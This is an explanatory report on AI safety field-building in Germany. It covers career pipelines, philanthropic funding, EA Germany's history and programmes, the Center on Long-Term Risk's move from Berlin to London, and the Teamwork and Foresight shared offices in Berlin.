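# The AI safety community in Berlin and field-building across Germany

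## AI safety work and the usual routes into it

AI safety is research, policy and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. The largest clusters of employers are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and Germany has nothing on that scale. It has volunteer groups and small nonprofits in Berlin and several university cities. They run meetups, reading groups, courses and shared offices in the hope that some participants will go on to work in AI safety.

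Field-building is work that increases the number, skill and connections of people in a field, rather than doing the field's research or policy work directly. A year spent organising a reading group produces no research, so it is worthwhile only if it leads other people to do something they would not otherwise have done. To judge the German groups, a reader therefore first needs to know what AI safety work is, who pays for it and how people usually get into it.

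### The work

Technical research has the best-developed training. Alignment researchers try to get an AI model to pursue the aims its developers intended. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer. People who build evaluations test what a model can do, and what it does when it has a chance to misbehave. Control researchers assume a model may have bad aims and look for ways to use it safely anyway. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free online course, covers these four areas. Technical work also includes computer security. Nearly half the AI company jobs on one prominent job board called for security skills, according to Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring.

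Governance work includes legal research, lobbying, advising officials and writing internal policy at an AI company. Many of these jobs exist in only one place. Żurek points out that people working on American policy will probably have to spend a lot of time in Washington, that those working on EU policy will probably have to live in Brussels, and that some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance. German citizenship is useful for jobs in Brussels but helps very little with jobs in Washington.

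Communication means explaining the risks to people outside the field, through journalism, books, videos or talks. Operations is everything that keeps an organisation running, such as contracts, payroll, hiring and events. A finance or legal specialist can come to an AI safety organisation from any industry, but Żurek found that people who manage programmes or staff usually need to know the field from the inside. Paid field-builders need to know it even better, since they have to guess which skills it will be short of in a few years.

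### Who pays for it

AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ their own safety researchers. Governments pay for bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Much of the remaining work, including most of the training for people entering the field, depends on a few philanthropic funders.

The largest of these is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says the new name reflects a wish to work with many donors, and reports that over $200 million of its giving that year, across all causes, came from people other than Tuna and Moskovitz. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the head of its AI grantmaking, puts its AI funding for technical safety, security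 and field-building at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Other donors are catching up. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who gives what, contains rough estimates for about a dozen funders. If one adds them up, Coefficient Giving supplied about seven dollars in ten in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. (Some money appears in the digest twice, because funders give to one another, so these shares are approximate.)

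A small group in Germany may still have trouble finding money, partly because grantmakers have little time. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications, and it names staff time as the main limit on its work. Żurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. She adds that Coefficient Giving does not fund some whole categories of project, which leaves promising ones struggling because they have no other large donor to turn to. A volunteer group that needs a few thousand euros is competing for the time of grantmakers who may be deciding on a grant of $160 million. Some funders do make small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, gives $5,000 to $200,000 at a time, though according to the bulletin its payments may currently be slow.

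### The size of the field

Nobody has published a reliable headcount of people working on AI safety for 2026. The latest good estimate Żurek found was from 2023, by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Todd has since put the number of people working on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, at "thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on familiarity with the organisations rather than a count. In November 2026, BlueDot Impact spoke of "only a few thousand people". Any exact figure would depend on how to count people such as a university researcher who splits the year between safety and ordinary machine learning.

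### From first contact to a first job

Routes into the field vary, but the usual sequence is first contact, an introductory course, a supervised project, a fellowship and then a job. Two institutions are often cited as the standard examples. BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit founded in 2022, runs free online courses and had trained more than 10,000 people by late 2026. MATS, a research and training nonprofit that works mainly from Berkeley and London, runs a fellowship with 631 alumni.

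A first contact with AI safety takes an evening at most and may be a talk, a video or a conversation with an enthusiastic friend. BlueDot Impact's shortest course takes 90 minutes, and Coefficient Giving refers newcomers to BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours. All of this is as easy in Germany as anywhere else, and a local group also gives newcomers someone they can ask questions.

The introductory course comes next. BlueDot Impact recommends that beginners take AGI Strategy, a 25-hour course about where AI is heading and what people might do about it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) In the five-week version, participants read for two or three hours a week, then discuss the material online for two hours with about eight others and a facilitator. They can also do the course in five days. The technical course takes 30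 hours. Both are free, and someone in Germany can complete them from home.

In a supervised project, participants produce work that other people can judge. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* allows 25 hours for this, with a one-hour check-in each week in a small group led by an expert. A typical participant reproduces a published result or extends a paper, then posts a write-up. The sprint is free and online, but applicants should already be comfortable writing code. Because 25 hours is very little time for research, the result is probably more useful as evidence of ability than as a contribution to knowledge. Several German groups offer a longer, part-time version called an incubator, in which participants carry out a research project under a mentor.

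Some people also attend a bootcamp around this point. ML4Good (2026) advertised four nine-day camps for September and October, one in the UK and three in France, with about 20 places each. Teaching, lodging and meals were free. A participant from Germany would have paid for travel and used a good part of their annual leave.

People taking this route leave Germany for the fellowship, a paid, time-limited research programme with a mentor. It is often the last step before a first job in the field. The MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 lasts 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London, with housing, meals and travel paid. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the full programme, which may be taxable. Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and more than 80 per cent of those who apply succeed. Other fellowships follow the same pattern.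 GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, for governance researchers, offered £12,000 for three months in London, and ERA's *Summer 2026 Fellowship* offered ten funded weeks in Cambridge.

A fellow therefore loses little money, and a student may well end up with more. The greater sacrifice is spending about three months away from a job, a degree or a family, with no promise of anything afterwards. MATS allows remote participation only for exceptional candidates, case by case, so most people cannot complete this stage from Germany. BlueDot Impact offers career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who would have to give up a salary.

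Żurek reports, from her own research, that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. She also expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish such programmes in 2026. The field has a few thousand people, and by some guesses one year's fellows may nearly equal the whole existing workforce, which makes the last stage difficult.

The main limit on jobs is a shortage of people to supervise newcomers. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them on the technical side. They described organisations that had money to hire but too few senior researchers to train anyone, and so took only people who needed little supervision. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague who had that experience. Fellowships matter so much because someone with an established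 reputation watches the fellow work for three months, though some interviewees thought this was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close guidance. MATS runs fellowships and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible, and Żurek's review also reports a shortage of mentors.

People who don't want to do research have a less structured route into AI safety. Most fellowships select for research skill, so a good organiser or manager may never get the three months of observation that a fellowship provides. MATS began to address this in 2026, when it moved to three cohorts a year and opened a track for founders and field-builders. Żurek thinks personal connections are the most promising way in for people who don't do research. If Żurek is right, a meetup where people get to know one another could help a future operations manager more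 than a future researcher.

### Conversion rates and counterfactual effects

Programmes often report a conversion rate, the share of people at one stage who reach the next. Funders should care instead about the counterfactual effect, which is how much a programme changed what its participants would otherwise have done.

Suppose forty people finish a course in a German city and two years later eight of them work in AI safety, a conversion rate of 20 per cent. If six of the eight had already settled on this career and would have entered it anyway, the counterfactual effect of the course is two people, or 5 per cent of the class. The field gains even less if those two took jobs that equally good applicants would have filled.

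BlueDot Impact followed up the 342 people to whom it had offered places on its 2022 alignment course. At the start, 18 of them worked on AI safety, and about two years later 123 did. Of the additional 105, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The organisers believed that the course had helped these 85 enter sooner, and that most of the other 20 would not have entered without it. So about a third of the people who were new to the field entered it, but only about 6 per cent can be credited entirely to the course. At roughly £440 a student, the course cost £1,400 for each person who entered and £7,500 for each of the 20.

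Even £7,500 looks cheap for a career, but the organisers assessed their own work, using application forms and a survey, with no comparison group. They also kept no proper record of attendance in 2022, so some of the 342 may hardly have taken part.

More recent figures are harder to use. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining an impactful role. It also says that hundreds of the more than 10,000 people it has trained now work on making AI go well, which is well below a quarter. Perhaps "graduates" is a much smaller group than people trained, or many of the roles are in other fields. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety or security, but a programme that accepts only a few of its many applicants would have a high rate even if it taught them nothing.

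### Where Germany starts from

Germany has many people who could do the technical work. SAIGE (Safe AI Germany), a national organisation that began in January 2026, cites official statistics showing that 35 per cent of German master's degrees are in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. This is the highest share in the EU, where the average is 25 per cent. SAIGE argues that almost none of this talent reaches AI safety.

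Germany has much less to offer at the later stages of the route. None of the companies that build the most capable AI models has its headquarters there, and the mentors MATS advertises come from organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a Californian research group. The German groups are also far apart. Berlin has several, Saarland in the far south-west has one that built its own research incubator, and in early 2026 SAIGE was helping volunteers to start others in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg.

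## Effective altruism groups and the research institute that left Berlin

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and use the most effective ways to help others. Many of its members prioritize AI risk, while others work on global poverty or animal welfare. The movement was an early source of people for AI safety in Germany. A research institute on AI risk also grew out of it and was based in Berlin for about three years. The institute moved to London in 2019, but the local EA groups stayed.

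### From Basel to Berlin

Much of the early organising for the German-speaking countries happened in Switzerland. At the end of 2015 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), in Basel, succeeded two Swiss associations that had promoted effective altruism. EAF counts its predecessors' years as its own, so it dates its community building in Germany, Switzerland and Austria to 2012 and the start of its research arm, the Foundational Research Institute, to 2013.

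Research was a small part of the work at first. In 2014 the two associations spent about 29,000 Swiss francs on it, less than 4 per cent of their total, and passed on more than 60 per cent as grants to other charities. In 2016 donors gave EAF about 878,000 francs without conditions, and it allocated half to the institute.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) opened its Berlin headquarters in the same year. Its staff grew from the equivalent of 13 full-time employees to more than 25, according to its report *Our plans for 2017*. Over 300 people came to its Berlin conference on reducing suffering in May, and over 250 to a general EA conference, EAGxBerlin, in October. AI safety was still a minority interest, accounting for $82,450, or 14 per cent, of the $586,400 that EAF raised for charities between January and September. About 70 per cent was for projects on global poverty.

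EAF also supported local groups in cities and at universities. It held four retreats for their leaders, wrote a guide for them and set up a German website. It counts more than 30 local groups in the three countries.

EAF's career coaching came closest to field-building for AI safety, since many of the conversations were about careers in the institute's subject. EAF estimates that just over 80 sessions in 2018 and 2019 led to "roughly 66 expected impact-adjusted significant plan changes". This figure seems to be an estimate of how far people's intentions shifted, weighted by the good that might follow. It doesn't show how many of those people ever took a job in AI safety.

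### Suffering on an astronomical scale

The institute's subject was narrow even within AI safety. Most people who worry about advanced AI fear that humanity will lose control of it or die out. The institute's researchers were more concerned about s-risks, their term for futures that contain far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. They think a future in which humanity survives could still be worse than one with nobody in it.

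Their research agenda, written mainly by the statistician Jesse Clifton, focuses on conflict. Suppose two powerful AI systems, or two groups of people using them, want incompatible things, and one threatens to cause great suffering unless the other gives way. Such a threat works best against someone who cares about suffering, so altruists are natural targets. If the target refuses, the side that made the threat may carry it out to keep its threats credible.

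The agenda therefore covers how AI systems could make commitments that others believe, and how they could bargain without destructive outcomes. One proposal is to give a system a surrogate goal. Its designers would make it also care about something harmless, hoping that anyone who wanted to threaten the system would threaten that thing rather than people or animals.

Whether this deserves priority depends on ethics as much as on forecasts. The institute, which became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, used *Our plans for 2020* to appeal to donors who put significant weight on preventing suffering, thought s-risks were not unlikely compared with very good futures, or thought the work neglected. It advised donors who did not accept its reasoning to give elsewhere.

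This specialism left the institute somewhat isolated. The institute said that researchers on s-risks and researchers on extinction had collaborated little until 2018, although both groups worried about AI, and that its work had received less attention as a result. It cut back on public moral advocacy and visited other research groups. It also worked with Nick Beckstead, then of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), on guidelines for how each side should write about the far future. Open Philanthropy gave EAF $1 million over two years. Berlin was an inconvenient location because the people the institute most needed to persuade were in Oxford, London and California.

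### The move to London

In late 2018 EAF announced that it would hand over most of its community building so that it could concentrate on s-risks from AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an international organisation that funds and advises EA groups, would take on part of this work, and a network for local groups and the groups themselves would take on the rest.

In the same document, *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2019*, the foundation conceded that it could not currently provide the excellent conditions for this research that universities, AI companies and other EA organisations often did. When a reader asked what set its research apart from that of similar organisations, the reply was "just the philosophical focus, not the geographic location".

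The team had recently moved in with Benckiser Stiftung Zukunft, a major German foundation, and seems to have paid no rent there. It still left for London the next year. When the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced its new name on 6 March 2020, it repeated that it had moved to better attract and retain staff and to collaborate with researchers in London and Oxford.

The staff dropped the old name partly because British law restricts the word "institute", and partly because they had come to think the name "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group. They also dropped the EAF brand, because they no longer did the community building for which they had chosen it and because people in Britain could easily confuse it with CEA.

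EAF budgeted about $77,000 per employee for 2019 ($925,000 for the equivalent of 12 full-time employees) and about $134,000 for 2020 ($994,000 for 7.4). It attributed the increase to the loss of free office space and the higher cost of living in London. The two budgets are not strictly comparable because the organisation's activities had also changed.

It is unclear whether Berlin was holding the institute back, because the institute published no count of candidates who had refused to live there or of staff who had left because of the city. It made two job offers in 2019, but one candidate declined and the other appointment failed within months. The institute blamed its own hiring process for this, and said it should have hired more slowly and understood the roles better.

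A better argument for moving came from the institute's study of unusually productive research groups, which persuaded the staff that their researchers, some of whom worked remotely, should be physically closer together. If a small, scattered team has to gather somewhere, it makes sense to choose a hub, a city with enough employers, funders and researchers in the field that people move there for the work.

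Some people in the institute's network opposed the move and thought its leaders had not considered it carefully. The Center on Long-Term Risk later listed this among its mistakes as a failure of communication, but did not say the decision itself was wrong.

Only six people were to work in the London office, so Berlin lost few jobs. The organisation had shrunk from more than 25 employees, mainly because it had spun off some projects and given up others. Berlin also lost a place where newcomers could meet researchers. In March 2019 the institute had held a two-day workshop in Berlin for junior researchers. Its workshop for experienced people, with 21 participants from organisations including DeepMind and OpenAI, was in the San Francisco Bay Area. For 2020 it planned further workshops in the Bay Area and near London, but none in Berlin.

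The local groups had lost their main supporter, EAF, before the institute left Berlin. EAF stopped supporting them because its strategy had changed, and would presumably have done so even if the institute had stayed.

According to Open Charities' *Center On Long-Term Risk*, the institute registered as a British charity in July 2021 and became independent of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) late that year. EAF's Swiss foundation has been in liquidation since December 2024, and its German association was no longer active by 2025.

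Its donation service did better. Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that directs donations to charities it considers effective, took the service over and has grown substantially. It raised €30 million in 2025 alone, and in 2026 EA Berlin's *How to fundraise € 110,000,000 for effective charities* advertised a talk about its work.

### The national association

Volunteers tried to fill the gap by founding a national network, known by its German initials, NEAD, at a retreat in Cologne on 5 October 2019. *Announcing the launch of the German Effective Altruism Network* introduced a team that included a paediatrician in Leipzig, an astrophysics student in Potsdam and an entrepreneur in Münster. One member, Manuel Allgaier, was organising EA Berlin full time on a grant from CEA, but the network itself was still looking for funding.

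EA Germany is now the umbrella organisation. *EA Germany's 2024 report, 2025 strategy and funding* (Tegeler and Gruban, 2024) reports that it had more than 100 members and that Germany had 29 active local groups, each with between 5 and 50 active members. More than 300 people took part regularly across the country. In a 2022 survey of the worldwide movement, Germany had the third-largest national community, with as many respondents as the Netherlands, Switzerland, France and Norway combined. Berlin, Munich and Aachen had the largest groups. The Munich group began in October 2015 and includes both professionals and students from the city's two big universities (EA Munich, *Effective Altruism Munich*).

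EA Germany expected to spend about €360,000 on its core activities in 2024, not counting its conference. CEA was the main funder, and Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing division also contributed. The money paid for the equivalent of 2.7 full-time staff, down from 4 the year before.

The staff thought of their work as a funnel. The newsletter had more than 3,800 subscribers. Each round of the introductory course received 40 to 45 applications, and 22 people completed the summer round. A career-planning course received about 50 applications a round, and 23 people completed it in the summer. These numbers are small for a country of more than 80 million people, and they cover every cause in EA. If a quarter of those who finished the two summer courses had chosen AI safety, that would have been about 11 people.

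Interest was also falling. Tegeler (2025), in *EA Germany's Strategy for 2025*, reported fewer applications to the introductory programmes over the previous 12 months. Attendance at the monthly call for group organisers had dropped from about 15 to fewer than 10. Tegeler also acknowledged that EA Germany did not know how reliable its measures of success were. For example, it had sent job recommendations to 320 people but had learned too little from them to judge whether this had helped.

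EA Germany responded by focusing more support on fewer people. It set a higher standard for its courses, planned a weekend seminar for holders of Germany's scholarships for gifted students, and began declining requests for personal conversations from people who had no plans or clear questions. It also handed routine support of local groups to CEA.

That handover did not quite fit the German groups, most of which are a mixture of university and city group. Tegeler confirmed to a reader that CEA's mentoring programme focused on university groups, although CEA had tried one round with city groups. EA Germany promised to keep helping any group that the programme excluded. Niels Doehring, who organised EAGxBerlin 2025, has since taken over from Tegeler as director and wants to hold more in-person events in Berlin.

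### Meetups and conferences in Berlin

EA Berlin's monthly meetup needs very little organisation. Severin Seehrich, one of the organisers, invited people to an evening at Teamwork, a shared office for EA organisations. Guests arrived at eight, had a round of short one-to-one conversations and then talked until ten or later. Fifteen people said they would come and 16 said they might. Newcomers were welcome, but Seehrich asked them to read about EA online first, because the organisers could not offer a full introduction that evening.

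EAGxBerlin is much bigger. The "x" means local organisers run the event with money and support from CEA. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Effective Altruism Global X Berlin 2017* announced about 300 participants. EA Germany has run the conference since 2022 and had about 500 participants in 2024. More than 500 people had registered for *EAGxBerlin 2025* before applications closed. The organisers advertised more than 600 participants for *EAGxBerlin 2026*, held from 13 to 15 November.

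Attendance is free, with a suggested donation of about €120 in 2025, but the organisers put the cost of an EAGx conference at €500 to €1,000 per person. That is €250,000 to €500,000 for 500 people, so one weekend may cost about as much as EA Germany's core work for a year.

Participants mainly get conversations in return. One software developer told EA Germany after the 2024 conference that people there had persuaded them to try technical AI safety research, which had interested them but seemed daunting. Field-builders hope for this kind of change, but this is a single comment, collected soon after the event and before the developer had started the research. EA Germany has published no figure for how many participants enter AI safety.

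The conference's intended audience has shifted a little. In 2025 the organisers listed students first among suitable participants. In 2026 they listed mid-career and late-career professionals first, and the only students they included were those in their final year. This probably suits a field short of supervisors, since experienced people need less training, but it may make the conference less useful as a first contact for undergraduates.

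Berlin is also a meeting place for rationalists, people who try to reason more accurately and who gathered around the online forum LessWrong, where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. The LessWrong Rationality Meetup Berlin advertised the 2026 LessWrong Community Weekend as a gathering of more than 250 people. The yearly event, held at a youth hostel on the Wannsee lake, is as much a social event as a conference, and participants offer many of the sessions.

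Berlin's rationalist and effective altruist communities have long overlapped. The same group's page lists fortnightly EA meetups in the offices of a vegetarian association among its activities. The city also hosted the AI Safety Europe Retreat in 2023, which was open to people interested in AI safety but not in either movement.

### Dependence on effective altruism

AI safety organisers in Germany have gained a good deal from EA, and some of the most useful help has been administrative. A foreign foundation that wants to pay someone in Germany has to deal with German employment law or leave the recipient to do so. EA Germany can act as the legal employer instead, and as of 2024 it had hired 12 people funded by international grants this way. One was Max Räuker, who was building the field of AI governance.

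EA Germany also receives and manages grants for projects without their own legal entity or bank account. In 2024 it did this for nine groups and projects, including the German branch of the bootcamp organiser ML4Good. It keeps 6 per cent of each grant to cover its costs. An AI safety group with three volunteers could hardly set up such services itself.

EA Germany decided against running AI safety programmes. In 2024 it looked into an introductory course, a website and newsletter, outreach to professionals, and events on particular causes. Tegeler and Gruban explained that it found no good fit for any of them and offered its notes to anyone who wanted to try. It was short of staff that year and had taken on too many experiments. It also represents every cause in EA, so it has less reason than a specialist group to persist with one of them.

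Relying on EA may also put people off. In *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard*, a newsletter for people who organise AI safety groups, Gergő (2025) wrote that people interested in AI safety but not EA often think EA conferences are not for them. Gergő, who works for ENAIS, a European network for AI safety, had seen several cases. Nobody seems to have counted how many people stay away from German events for this reason, which would be difficult because the organisers never meet them.

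Gergő tells these people that they do not have to be interested in EA to attend. Much of the programme is about AI safety, and many participants, including Gergő, come only to meet others in the field. Organisers of AI safety groups should therefore tell their members plainly that they are welcome.

This is good advice, but the people who stay away have some reason to. The application form for EAGxBerlin asks about engagement with EA, and in 2025 the organisers told applicants that they were mostly looking for such engagement. The general guidance for EAGx conferences describes them as primarily for people who already know EA's core ideas. It allows exceptions, such as for applicants who are less invested in EA but whose studies or profession would make them useful to other participants, so a machine learning engineer with no interest in EA could well get in.

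Many leading figures in EA would keep EA and AI safety further apart, at least in public. In a survey of invitees to a forum for EA leaders, respondents mostly agreed that outreach for AI safety should usually leave out EA ideas, with an average of 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed about as strongly, at 5.6, that outreach for EA should usually discuss AI safety. On this view, EA groups should keep sending people into AI safety, but the field also needs a way to bring people in without going through EA.

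Gergő's newsletter listed EA Germany's community-building retreat of 21 to 23 March 2025 as open to AI safety organisers, who face many of the same problems as organisers of EA groups. In April, Tegeler announced that EA Germany would hold no more retreats of this kind because the last one had drawn only about 20 applications and 16 participants. The last one was almost certainly the March retreat, since the two in 2024 had about 25 people each.

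Tegeler directed organisers to CEA's international retreat or to one yearly gathering of about 70 people from across the German EA community. An AI safety organiser with no interest in EA now had less reason to attend either. AI Safety Berlin, a volunteer group started a few weeks before the March retreat, was already holding events under its own name.

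## Two shared offices in Berlin: Teamwork and the Foresight node

Berlin has two shared offices where people interested in AI safety can work. Effektiv Spenden, the charity that took over the Effective Altruism Foundation's donation service, opened Teamwork in 2021 for people in effective altruism. The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, opened its Berlin node in April 2026 and offers research grants and computing power as well as desks. Both organisations believe that people who share a room help one another in ways they would not online. This is plausible, but an office costs far more than a monthly meetup, so company alone does not justify the expense.

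### Teamwork

Many people in Berlin's EA community work alone or for an employer somewhere else. In May 2021 Effektiv Spenden rented a 200-square-metre office where they could work together, have lunch and ask one another for advice. Its staff also thought that being around like-minded people would help with motivation. Early users included employees of CEA and of Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their donations, and several people starting new EA projects. Effektiv Spenden's *EA Hub Berlin German EA content*, a request for funding after the first year, lists more than 20 organisations whose people had worked there, including OpenAI.

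The office is in Wedding, an inner-city district in the north-west, which keeps the rent low. But one person who had wanted to work there for two weeks decided against it because the journey from Neukölln, in the south-east, took 45 minutes by underground. Effektiv Spenden replied that a nice office in a very central location would cost at least three times as much, and that some of the regulars lived nearby.

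In September 2023 it remodelled the office, mainly to reduce noise. In *An invitation to the Berlin EA co-working space TEAMWORK*, the office manager, Johanna Schröder (2024), offered up to 15 desks and a room for workshops and events, all free. Anne Schulze's later fundraising appeal, *Teamwork*, lists about 22 desks, two meeting rooms, four phone booths and a communal kitchen. The higher number may include desks for Effektiv Spenden's own staff of about six.

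Anyone who wants to join, visit, hold an event or bring a team for a retreat has to apply. On Teamwork's application form, people describe their work and their involvement with EA. The staff may ask for references, and they warn that they can't offer everyone a desk. An AI safety researcher with no interest in EA would have little to write in the required field about EA involvement, and such researchers have much the same difficulty with EAGxBerlin.

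AI safety is only one of the subjects that people at Teamwork work on. Schulze described most users as EA professionals who worked remotely, in research or operations, on global health, animal welfare, climate change or global catastrophic risks. One organisation besides Effektiv Spenden was based there, and it worked on both AI and climate policy. Effektiv Spenden has not published how many desks go to people in AI safety.

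Teamwork may still matter to the field, because remote workers are the people who can most easily stay in Germany. They already have jobs but lack colleagues. A free desk among people with similar concerns gives them colleagues and could plausibly keep a few of them from moving to London.

### Who pays for the free desks

In the early days the office cost about €3,500 a month, including heating, insurance and cleaning. Effektiv Spenden had also spent about €11,000 on furniture and other initial costs, and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to EA groups and projects, paid about €14,000 for the four phone booths. At first, nearly everyone who used the office paid rent for their desk, but the rent did not cover the costs, and Effektiv Spenden made up the difference from the budget for its main work.

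After a year, Teamwork asked donors for €48,000 a year so that it could stop charging its users. It also asked for €50,000 to improve the rooms and €18,000 for three years of fibre-optic internet, because its two separate connections kept failing. One reader liked Effektiv Spenden's other plans but was "unconvinced by the coworking space" and sent criticisms privately. In response, the staff set up an anonymous feedback form. They thought more money would solve some of the problems, but that others would remain unless a bigger organisation such as CEA opened its own office in Berlin, which they did not expect.

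Most of the outside money that followed seems to have come from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. *Effektiv Spenden*, a grant notice from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, records about $2.3 million for the charity's general work in November 2022. A separate Good Ventures notice describes up to $109,000 towards a two-year lease on the Berlin office, but it is unclear which two years this covered. The grant may have allowed Effektiv Spenden to stop charging rent, which it no longer did by May 2024, or it may have come later and paid for the current lease, which runs until 2027.

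Schulze appealed for $45,000, about half of the running costs for 2025. Effektiv Spenden would cover the other half, since it needs an office anyway and occupies two of the rooms. The total of roughly $90,000, or about $4,100 a desk for the year, includes a half-time office manager, cleaning, coffee and snacks.

This is cheap by the standards of the movement. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Canada Toronto Coworking Space* describes a grant of about $135,000 for one year's lease on an office for about 15 people working on AI safety, or $9,000 a person. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy also recommended $7.6 million to refurbish and lease an office for about 50 people in Harvard Square, near Boston. Over the five-year lease, that comes to more than $30,000 a person each year. The three budgets cover somewhat different things, but that alone can't explain differences this large. Neel Nanda,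 an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave $100 to Teamwork though he had never used it, partly because the rates were so low.

Few others gave, and the appeal had raised $1,868, about 4 per cent of its target. That total is weak evidence about demand. The people who benefit most from a shared office are few and often not rich, and they had little reason to pay for something they were already getting free. The donors also may not have been spending their own money. *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* describes a donation round that seems to have run at about the same time as the appeal and gave each participant $100 or more to pass on to projects of their choice. If Teamwork took part, its total mostly shows how it fared against other projects competing for small gifts.

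If donations fell short, Effektiv Spenden could pay the rest from its own budget or charge rent again. Schulze was reluctant to charge rent because the charity would have to sign a contract with each subtenant and add 19 per cent VAT. Businesses can often reclaim the tax, but remote employees usually can't.

Ecosia, a search engine company that rents out desks in the same district, gives an idea of the market price. From April 2025 it charged €61 a month for the use of a desk one day a week, so a full-time desk cost €305 a month, or €363 with tax. At that price, 22 desks would bring in about €80,000 a year before tax if people rented all of them full time, which is close to the whole cost of running Teamwork. Real income would be lower, and some members would presumably go back to working at home.

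Effektiv Spenden can probably afford to keep the office open, but it is less clear that it should. The charity exists to raise donations, and about €45,000 might cover most of the cost of another fundraiser. In the first year, its own staff said they did not want investment in the office to come at the expense of their core business.

Teamwork was still open in late 2026. EA Berlin held its *Women & Genderqueer EA Meetup* there one evening in June, and its *Effective Altruism Berlin* listed another event at the same address in November. Effektiv Spenden does not appear to have announced what will happen when the lease ends in 2027.

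Munich has a much smaller shared office, Teamwork Munich, which opened in April 2024 near Sendlinger Tor, in the city centre. It has three desks and room for evening events of up to 20 people. The organisers describe it as a place for people inspired by EA and AI safety. It was privately funded, and they promised free use until at least the end of 2024. Eighteen people came to a party for its first six months. The office is small for a city of a million and a half people, but it may be enough for a group that mainly needs a room for evening events.

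### Grants, desks and computers at the Foresight node

The Foresight Institute opened offices in Berlin and San Francisco on 1 April 2026. It calls them nodes because it hopes they will be the first of many in a worldwide network. A partner organisation in Cape Town has since started a third. The Berlin node is in the Cambridge Innovation Center's campus for start-ups and established companies, which opened in 2024. It is close to Neukölln, so it may suit the person who found Wedding too far away.

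Most of Teamwork's users arrive with a salary from somewhere else, but Foresight Institute will also pay people to do research. Applicants can ask for a grant, a free desk, free computing power or any combination of these. Some of the computers are on the premises, which suits researchers who handle private data and don't want to send it to a cloud company.

As of mid-2026, the two nodes together awarded about $3 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to $100,000, according to Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. A grant in that range would support one person for six weeks to a little over a year at the weekly stipend that MATS pays its fellows. Foresight Institute raised the lower end of the range to $30,000 for the round that closed on 31 October 2026. It expects to take about three months to review the applications, so successful applicants should hear early in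 2027.

Foresight strongly prefers applicants who will work at a node in person, because it thinks most of the value comes from residents collaborating outside the scheduled events. It gives funding alone only in exceptional cases. The October call also allowed people to come to a node for a concentrated period of work instead of attending regularly.

This condition could change where Foresight's grants go. Most of the researchers on its list of earlier grantees are at universities and nonprofits in the United States and Britain. Georgios Kaissis, at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, is one of the few exceptions. A grant that comes with a desk in Berlin gives researchers in Germany a reason to stay and might attract others from abroad.

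The node does much less for beginners. Foresight gives priority to strong teams with proven expertise and expects concrete results within one to three years. Grantees get access to its advisers, but unlike MATS, Foresight does not advertise a mentor for each of them. Someone who has just finished an introductory course would be unlikely to win a grant and would probably struggle to use it well. The node suits people who can already run their own project, but Berlin's meetups and courses mostly attract people at an earlier stage.

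Bradley Royes, the node's manager, recorded its first two months in *A Node Manager's Diary*. Residents spend one day a week together, with lunch followed by short talks about their work, and people from AI Safety Berlin join them every second week. The first residents he mentions include Aurélien Nicolas, a grantee who develops cryptographic methods for identifying AI agents and holding them accountable when they exchange data. Madeleine Parker started a discussion group on programming with AI agents. In May, Kazik Pogoda ran a 12-hour workshop on building agents that carry out research, the first event a resident had organised alone.

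### How much of the programme is AI safety

In mid-2026 Foresight was funding seven areas of research, two of which come close to what most people in the field mean by AI safety. The security programme uses AI to find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them. The programme on decentralised and cooperative AI is about how systems that belong to different people could negotiate and work together. It resembles the research on bargaining between AI systems that the Center on Long-Term Risk took to London in 2019.

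Two more areas partly overlap with safety. One is private AI, which includes ways for a model to process data without exposing it. The other covers general tools for science and better forecasting, which might help people prepare for rapid change.

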